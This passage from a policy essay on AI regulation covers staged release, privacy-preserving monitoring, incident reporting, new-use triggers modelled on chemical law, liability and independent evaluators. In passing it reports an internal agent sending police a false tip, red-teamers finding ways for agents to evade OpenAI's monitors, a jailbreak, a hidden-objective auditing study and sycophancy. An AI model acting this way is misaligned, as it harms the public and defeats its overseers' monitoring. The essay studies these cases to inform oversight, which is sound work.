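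A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but doing so does not reverse all of the model's effects. For example, it would not return money stolen with the model's help. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. A regulator should therefore ask how much damage would remain after the model was withdrawn, and how quickly anyone would notice the harm.

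The case for more review also depends on how much a test can reveal before release. Testers can learn a lot about hacking in a few days, so a short delay provides useful information. They can learn very little about slow effects on users, so a longer review would mostly delay the evidence that comes from use. Gans's argument is strong for such effects, though it supports starting with a small group of users more than it supports releasing to everyone at once.

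The harm caused by delay is often the easiest of these to reduce. Reviewers can start before the developer has finished its own checks. While they examine a model, they can let hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems. They can also skip models that are clearly weaker than ones already on sale. Each of these steps makes review worthwhile at a lower chance of harm from the model.

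On these grounds, a regulator could reasonably insist on testing a model's hacking ability before its developer publishes the weights, and let the developer of an online writing assistant update it without approval. The hardest case is a model that might do irreversible harm that no existing test can detect. Holding it back is useful if someone is developing a better test and has a fair chance of succeeding. If nobody is, the regulator will know no more in a year than it does today, and has to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

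## Handling uses that appear after release

A regulator that allows a release despite its doubts can attach conditions and change them as people find new uses for the model. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. As Carpenter and Ezell note, the FDA can require more trials after it approves a drug, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. It can use these powers even if it did not predict the use that caused the problem.

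### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and larger ones in May, August and November, while outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. Anthropic staged its release of Mythos by choosing who could use it first.

Releasing a model to a small group first limits how many people a fault can hurt before the developer finds it. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. If 1,000 people each use it ten times a day, they will use it 300,000 times in a month. That should produce about three failures, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. If the model were instead released to the public and used 10 million times a day, it would reach 300,000 uses in about 43 minutes, but it would fail about 100 times a day until the developer noticed the fault and fixed it.

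Somebody has to recognise a failure and report it. If users report only one failure in ten, the chance that the developer hears of any during that first month falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. The regulator should therefore base the size of a stage on how many failures users are likely to report.

The first users also need to be varied. Security engineers at Amazon and Google could teach Anthropic a lot about how defenders use Mythos, but very little about what a landlord or a teenager would do with it. A second stage that admitted ten times as many engineers would still leave most of the unforeseen uses undiscovered.

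### Monitoring use while protecting privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a regulator should hesitate to require anyone to read the conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that makes most of this reading unnecessary. One of Anthropic's models summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group, and the system discards groups that come from too few accounts. Staff see the descriptions and how common each kind of use is.

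This method can reveal a spreading habit, such as asking a chatbot for personal advice. But the rule that protects privacy also hides the rarest uses. If staff can see a group only once it includes 1,000 accounts, they will not learn of a new use until 1,000 people have adopted it. Developers therefore also run automatic filters that flag individual conversations about a few serious dangers, but someone has to choose those dangers in advance.

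*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes a similar compromise for medical AI. Hospitals that use the same device would pool summary figures on its errors. The manufacturer would not see patients' records or show the hospitals its code. Comparing hospitals could reveal that a device works badly in one of them because staff there use it differently. The manufacturer would also repeat its original tests, at longer intervals if the results stayed stable.

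An AI regulator could likewise ask the developer for overall figures, such as the share of conversations that fit no known category, and send inspectors to check how the developer calculated these figures.

### Incident reports

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in State Department visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Little came of either, because the forms were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that Anthropic told the authorities months after the events and had apparently discovered them only recently, while reviewing its logs. The White House then ordered the leading developers to disclose any such incidents immediately.

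Reporting deadlines, such as those in some state laws, usually start when a company learns of an incident. If a company never searches its logs, it may not learn of an incident and the deadline may never start. An authorisation should therefore also require regular searches.

Reports of near misses are useful too. Coleman and Pencina would collect reports of malfunctions that harmed nobody, because these give early warning that a device is unreliable. At the water plant in the earlier example, an operator might have spotted the low-chlorine alarm in eleventh place on a quiet night. A report then would have been more useful than one after the accident, because there was still time to act.

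### The American rules on new uses of chemicals

Reports and monitoring are of little use unless someone has to act on them. American chemical law has a well-developed way to force a new decision. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. A chemical that the EPA reviewed as a factory ingredient may later be used in a household spray, so the agency can also issue a "significant new use rule", which requires companies to notify it before they start certain uses.

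According to EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*, the agency must consider all relevant factors before it calls a use significant and new, including:

- how much of the chemical companies are likely to make and process
- how far the use changes the way people or the environment are exposed
- how far it increases the amount and length of exposure
- how companies are likely to make, distribute and dispose of the chemical

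The regulations provide standard wording for these rules, which is reproduced on FindLaw. A rule may cover, for example, use in a consumer product, production above a stated volume, or any use "other than as described" in the company's original notice. The EPA has applied that last wording to a polyfluorohydrocarbon whose permitted uses are confidential (J. J. Keller Compliance Network). The wording covers uses nobody has imagined, because the agency only has to describe the ones it has examined.

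A rule can also protect the safeguards that an approval depended on. Under one rule in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, handling a chemical without the engineering controls that the EPA had required is a significant new use.

Companies that make, import or process the chemical for a new use must notify the EPA at least 90 days before they begin. Ordinary consumers don't have to give notice. Anyone who sells the chemical must tell buyers about the rule. One company's notice does not normally cover the others. EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA* explains that they must file their own until the agency amends the rule, although several companies can file together.

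The EPA must then decide. If it finds that the use is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order, which may require tests, protective equipment or limits on distribution. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it can restrict or forbid the use. As the law firm Bergeson & Campbell points out, the new use is in effect illegal until the agency has decided and taken any action needed. So a slow agency can keep a company waiting well beyond 90 days.

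Rules that apply only to new uses may not cover a use that regulators discover late. In December 2023 the EPA ordered Inhance Technologies to stop producing PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals, when it treated plastic containers. A federal appeals court threw out the orders in March 2024. It held that the EPA could not call this a new use because Inhance had been treating containers this way for about 40 years. A developer could make the same argument about a use of an AI model that became common before anybody noticed it.

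### What a trigger for an AI model would cover

A regulator could not simply copy the wording "other than as described" as its trigger for AI, because in the earlier illustration new kinds of conversation would set it off 300,000 times a day. The trigger should instead cover changes that make a mistake more harmful or remove a protection.

| Trigger in the chemical rules | Possible equivalent for an AI model | Who gives notice |
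|---|---|---|
| Use other than as described in the original notice | Connecting the model to a kind of system that the review did not cover, such as industrial controls, payments or medical equipment | The company making the connection |
| Use in a consumer product | Offering the public a model authorised only for trained professionals | The company offering it |
| Volume above a stated limit | Growth of a sensitive use, such as advice on mental health, beyond a stated number of people | The developer |
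| Use without the required engineering controls | Removing a filter, or a human approval step, on which the authorisation relied | Whoever removes it |
| A change in the kind or amount of exposure | Adding tools or training that take the model past a stated score on a test of dangerous abilities | Whoever adds them |

The water company would have had to give notice before connecting the office assistant to its control room, and the regulator could have asked for a trial on old alarms. The operator who copies alarms into a chatbot on a night shift would not have to notify anyone. But if thousands of operators began doing this, the developer should see it in its monitoring and have to report it.

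The limit on sensitive uses might also have helped with the sycophantic update of GPT-4o. If growth in requests for personal advice had been a trigger, OpenAI would have had a reason to test how the model handled such conversations before changing the model's personality. Such a rule would also avoid the argument Inhance used to win its case, because it would apply to growth in a use whether or not the use was new.

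Ninety days is too long for many of these changes. If a developer replaces a model after 10 to 15 months, a 90-day wait takes up a fifth to a third of the model's life. A regulator might require a 30-day wait before someone connects a model to physical equipment, but let a use that looks harmless continue while it investigates.

An independent reviewer could also approve some changes in advance. The FDA already does this for medical devices through a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes that the manufacturer does not control are harder to handle. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect updates to a model that another company supplies. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that device makers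 could repeat a fixed set of tests every night.

Companies will design products to fall just outside any sharply defined trigger for review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA that the agency's grid of risk levels had this problem, and asked for requirements that increase gradually with risk. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking for a one-page notice for smaller changes and a full review only for the largest.

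### Restriction and withdrawal

A regulator that finds a problem can sometimes order a narrower fix than withdrawing the whole model, such as disabling one tool, limiting a function to customers with verified identities, or returning to an earlier version. These orders are easier to justify on incomplete evidence and do less damage to customers who were using the model safely.

The authorisation should state in advance who can order a model's withdrawal and how quickly the developer must obey. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update quickly without being ordered to, but a developer that disagrees with the regulator may keep a profitable model running during a legal dispute.

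### The FDA's proposed trade

In its August 2026 paper on generative AI in medical devices, the FDA asked whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways a manufacturer could do this monitoring: repeating the original tests against fixed pass marks, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for a gradual decline in performance.

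Innolitics strongly favours monitoring devices after sale. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the device and can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has an interest in cheaper approvals because its clients are device makers, but its point about unpredictable failures is sound.

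Coleman and Pencina also want more monitoring, but still consider review before sale necessary. They would focus the monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. The American Hospital Association took a similar view before the FDA's paper appeared. 24x7 reports that the association warned that monitoring low-risk tools could divert attention from those used in diagnosis and treatment.

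Most doubts about the trade concern whether the monitoring would happen. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report on their own products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the attention to monitoring but thinks current standards are too loose. In Owens's experience, vendors do not always make sure their products keep working well. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale, but Coleman and Pencina note the agency has described its authority as limited and lacks the staff to do much more.

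The FDA may also be less willing than its question suggests to accept data gathered after sale in place of some of the evidence required before it. Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance allowed such data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the device centre has been reluctant to accept this in practice. One pilot scheme already goes further by letting selected companies gather real-world data while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. MedTech Dive reports that one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

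The trade makes sense for a device whose mistakes a doctor will usually notice and correct, but much less sense for a general chatbot, because nobody routinely finds out what happened to the person who took its advice.

### Studies that companies promise and do not finish

Drug companies often promise further studies as a condition of approval. Moore and Furberg (2014) followed up on the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 such commitments. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26. Some of the others may not have been due yet, but doctors had been prescribing the drugs throughout.

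A company has less reason to hurry a study once its product is on sale, especially if the results might be bad. The regulator may not want to withdraw a useful medicine because paperwork is late.

An AI regulator would need faster studies, since after five years the model studied would probably have been off the market for about four. But frequent releases give the regulator an advantage, because it could refuse to consider a developer's next model until the studies on the last one were finished. It could also borrow a condition from the EPA, which can require toxicity tests once production of a chemical reaches a certain volume. A developer might be allowed to serve a million people immediately, but have to deliver a study of long-term users before it served ten million.

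### Models that nobody can recall

All these conditions depend on the developer still controlling the model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum, which ended Meta's staged release because the company could not get them back.

After a developer publishes weights, it cannot see what people do with the model or make them install a safer version. A regulator can still impose duties on a bank or hospital that uses the model, because it can find them, but it can do little about an anonymous criminal running the model on a rented computer. Kahn reports that Sam Altman told Politico increasingly powerful open models would bring "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", though Altman's company competes with the makers of those models.

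Open weights also have advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model closely, and a hospital that runs its own copy does not have to send patients' records to a developer. A regulator can keep many of these benefits by treating publication as a separate decision. The developer would first offer the model on its own servers for some months, and the regulator would use what it learned during that period to decide whether publication was safe. This would expose some faults while the developer could still repair them, though it would not reveal everything people might do with the weights.

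### Harms that are over before anyone reports them

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over AISI's simulated company network. A criminal using a similar model that lacked safeguards might steal a company's files overnight. Even if the developer reported the attack the next morning, the report would come too late to help that company, though it might protect others.

Even a fast response may not prevent the harm. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the developer can close the account, but the person still has the instructions. Incident reports help most when the same failure is likely to happen again and each case does limited damage, and least when the first case is a disaster.

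### Strict liability

Some people would rather make developers pay for harm than have a regulator supervise them. Under strict liability, a company is responsible for the harm it causes even if it was careful and meant no harm. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts anyone, whatever precautions the owner took. Kahn reports that the idea was gaining support in October 2026, as developers disclosed more incidents involving their own agents.

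Strict liability is attractive for unforeseen uses because, unlike a standard of reasonable care, it largely removes the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. However, courts usually apply strict liability only to the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. A tiger's owner would be liable for a mauling, but probably not if a visitor tripped over the tiger while it slept. Judges would have to decide which harms are characteristic of a model that has so many uses.

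Kahn sees three drawbacks to strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Open-source AI could suffer because a developer that publishes weights would have to pay for the acts of strangers it cannot control. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might decide to do the customers' work itself.

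Liability might not work, for several reasons. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn which model they used, or whether they used one. Bankruptcy, which Guerreiro and colleagues raised, can also be a very large problem. If a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, and it has a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the danger. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to cover such losses, but they would struggle to price harms that nobody has seen.

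Liability works better alongside review than in place of it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the two coexist in many fields, with some friction. Coleman and Pencina expect fear of lawsuits to persuade manufacturers to join their voluntary monitoring scheme. A legislator could use strict liability for the many moderate harms that a developer can afford, and reserve review before release for harms that would bankrupt it.

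### Which harms can wait until after release

The damage that a repeated failure does before the developer stops it is roughly

total damage ≈ failures per day × (days to notice + days to stop) × damage per failure

If a model fails 100 times a day and its developer takes three days to notice and another day to act, 400 failures will occur. If the developer takes six months to notice, there will be more than 18,000. A regulator can leave a harm to be handled after release if each failure does little damage, the harm will be noticed soon, and the developer can still change the model. Invented references in legal drafts, clumsy summaries and needless refusals usually meet these conditions.

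Slow effects on users, such as growing dependence on a chatbot's advice, may go unnoticed for years after release. Tests before release also reveal little about them, so a regulator should make the developer pay for a long-term study by independent researchers, and should limit the number of users until the first results arrive.

A regulator cannot wait until after release to address a harm if the first case could be a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone shut down a power grid or make a weapon that could kill thousands. It also cannot wait to examine a model's dangerous abilities if the developer intends to publish the weights, because conditions imposed later will not reach every copy.

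## Choosing who does the review

Somebody has to examine a model for urgent dangers before release, and the developer is the obvious candidate. Its staff built the model and can start testing it months before anyone else. Difficulty is usually a reason to get help, though some critics of outside review suggest that general-purpose models are so hard to test that regulators should leave the work to developers. According to the parity argument, if nobody can foresee every use, the developer can't either. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of the work the developer and outside reviewers each do better.

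### What outsiders add

A company that trains language models may employ nobody who has grown a virus or run a power station. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. One reason OpenAI gives for inviting outsiders in, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), is that they "protect against blind spots".

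In 2026, two researchers from Redwood Research and the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports that the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

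Outsiders also think of different ways to misuse a model, and two teams that work separately can estimate how much both have missed. Suppose the developer's testers find 40 flaws and an outside team finds 30, of which 12 are also on the developer's list. The outsiders have found 12 of the developer's 40, or 30 percent. If they have found 30 percent of all the flaws there are, the total is about 100:

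total flaws ≈ (developer's finds × outsiders' finds) / finds in common = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different flaws out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low if both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which is likely if they have similar backgrounds. It is also invalid if the outsiders see the developer's list before they start.

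An outsider with no stake in the release may also describe the same evidence differently. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement was consistent with its central estimate but gave readers a more reassuring impression than METR thought the evidence supported.

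#### Researchers whom nobody has hired

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers in computing, law, security and policy, argues that developers also need help from people who have no contract with them. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel, describe a spectrum in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, from a company's own staff, through researchers it hires, to researchers who have no contract with it.

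A researcher who looks for flaws without a contract risks a lawsuit, because the company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering". There is often no proper channel for reporting a flaw, either. As a result, many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer. Similar models often have the same flaw, but their developers may never hear about it.

The paper proposes four remedies:

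- a standard report that explains how to reproduce the flaw and, where relevant, how often it occurs
- a promise by developers not to sue researchers who follow stated rules
- rewards for finding safety flaws as well as security flaws
- a central body that passes each report to every company it affects

These would mostly help after release, because a researcher without a contract can rarely get access to an unreleased model. They complement review before release well but can't replace it.

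### What developers have that outsiders lack

Developers can see much more of their models than most outsiders can. In an Anthropic-led experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. Four teams are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a skilled reviewer with poor access may miss something important.

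Developers also know how to get the best performance from their own models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside testers on setting up its programming agent. A reviewer who sets up the tools badly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Developers can also test models sooner than outside reviewers can. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy network, whereas a developer can test each version of a model during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier.

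A developer can share most of these advantages by giving outside reviewers early access to its models, records and staff. It will find it much harder to make its own employees as indifferent to the launch date as outsiders are. The best arrangement is therefore probably for developers to do most of the testing and for outsiders to check it, repeat the most important parts and add tests of their own.

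### A survey of 76 experts

Many specialists favour outside review. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to judge 27 safety measures, and 76 replied. The respondents rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, then chose the ten they thought would work best together.

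| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests for dangers | 63–83% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents included outside audits in their ten, and 98 percent thought such audits technically feasible.

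The survey measured opinions, and the sample leaned towards people who worry about AI. About 40 percent of respondents worked at non-profit organisations, and only six worked in industry. Three of the survey's six researchers, including the lead author, were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules.

The instructions matter even more, because respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that somebody carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Critics of outside review doubt those things. Risk assessments, which developers can carry out themselves, also scored about as well as outside audits, so the survey does not show that outsiders do better work. Some respondents did warn that a company assessing its own model might be biased towards releasing it, while others pointed out that auditors have no standard methods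 yet.

### The arrangements of late 2026

The main arrangements differ in what the reviewer can see, what the public learns and whether anyone can stop a release.

| Arrangement | Outside examination | What the public learns | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | METR's reports, minus Anthropic's redactions | None |
| Four organisations inside OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Their published findings, minus OpenAI's redactions | None |
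| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers appoint evaluators, and the Commission can demand access | Little, because the full reports go to the AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Not compulsory | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not compulsory | The developer's safety framework | None |
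| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | The developer's safety framework | None |
| US government testing centre | Models that developers choose to submit | Very little since it stopped publishing its reports | None of its own |

#### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. In October six METR staff began work with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require the evaluators to remove certain sensitive information.

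This is an improvement on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping rival developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

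Amodei compared the scheme to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank. But Gyges wrote before METR published its November assessment, which revealed things Anthropic had left out of its public account.

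#### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The access is narrower than Altman had suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

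Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Its published terms are unusually detailed:

- OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
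- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused to show it. The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, since unreleased models attacked Hugging Face.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

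NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx says conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such schemes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

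Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well be useful, but a regulator should not count it as an independent review.

#### External evaluation in Europe

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must appoint qualified outside evaluators to test for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's assessment, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception may matter for some time, because few organisations can do this work.

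The code lets the developer choose the evaluator, which gives evaluators a reason to please their customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that measured how much harm this can do. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the experiment changed the rules for a random group of factories. Auditors in this group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

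Measuring smoke is much simpler than testing an AI model, and there are too few AI evaluators to assign at random from a long list. But a regulator could collect fees from developers and pay the evaluators itself. The Commission can also avoid the problem by appointing independent experts and giving them access to a model.

#### State laws in the United States

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives state bodies some means of checking their claims. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days. When a large developer releases a new model, it must disclose how involved outside evaluators were, but it does not have to use any.

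New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. If developers keep replacing their models every 10 to 15 months, an annual audit will be better suited to checking a company's safety process than to checking each model before release.

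### How a government reviewer can lose its independence

Developers are not the only ones who may want a reassuring result. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers there. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) White House, also describes an organisation in poor shape:

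- The centre's first director of the year lost the job within days of being hired, the next resigned after a few months, and nobody has permanently replaced them.
- Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.
- It has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

Critics fear that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. An elected government is entitled to set a testing agency's priorities. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders could not tell if someone had as long as the centre publishes nothing.

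A reviewer also needs someone to check its work. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA helps set the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time and cost, but would let people with security clearance check a test that the public cannot see.

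### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

A government can also act without disclosing the standard it is applying. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a critical account of what happened. Anthropic had decided to give more people access to its Fable and Mythos models, but the government then barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Another private organisation had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials, who assured it that the model was safe.

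Cato mainly objects to how the government reached its decision. The justification was based on verbal evidence, and no expert evaluation was reported. There was no published standard for what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough to return. Anthropic had no formal way to appeal, so it negotiated in private.

Cato's criticism is strong, even though Cato opposes approval regulation and the government may have had classified evidence it couldn't share. A developer cannot aim for a standard it has never seen, and nobody can tell whether the government would treat a rival's model the same way. Cato considers this informal process worse in some ways than a formal licence, because an agency like the FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

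The government could publish a standard without revealing the details of a secret test. For example, it could announce that a model fails if, with its safeguards on, it can take over a defended network of a certain size, but keep the network's design secret. It could then give the developer the full results and let an independent panel with security clearance hear an appeal.

### Britain's case against compulsory testing

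The British government opposes a law on testing for a reason unrelated to unforeseen uses. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models, including those with downloadable weights, before commercial release. Metreweli compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli also contrasted the £80 million that AISI receives with annual worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much.

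The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation the next day. The most advanced models come from the United States and China, and Reynolds feared that their developers might stop offering them in a country that acted alone. He told the BBC that losing access to them "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Britain would then lack the tools it needed to defend itself against attackers who had them. The government prefers to seek an international agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

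This argument depends on how developers would respond to a British law, not on whether testers can list every use of a model. Some evidence suggests that developers might avoid the British market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a much smaller market. But leading American developers already let AISI test models before release, so a law requiring them to continue would add little to their burden. A law that let AISI delay or refuse a release would be more likely to drive them away.

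Britain's access is insecure even without a new law. The American export controls in June cut off British users along with everyone else. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, the Trump administration had also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and dropped that request only in October. A country that relies on foreign developers' goodwill can lose early access whenever the developers or their government change their minds. An international agreement would help, but Britain may wait a long time for one.

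### Questions to ask about a reviewer

A legislator or board member can learn a lot about a review by asking a few questions. The answers should be published with the results.

To find out whether the review is independent:

- Who chose the reviewers, who pays them and who can end their work? The Gujarat experiment suggests that it should not be the company under review.
- What did the reviewers ask to see, and what did the company refuse?
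- Who can remove material from the report or delay it? Reviewers should at least be free to say when a redaction affects their conclusions.
- Have the reviewers worked for the developer, or might they soon? The field is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.
- Does a government reviewer answer to officials who want a particular result?

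To find out whether it is competent:

- Did the reviewers have the best available tools, enough time and a version of the model without safeguards?
- Can they find a fault that somebody has deliberately planted? The hidden-aim experiment shows how to check.
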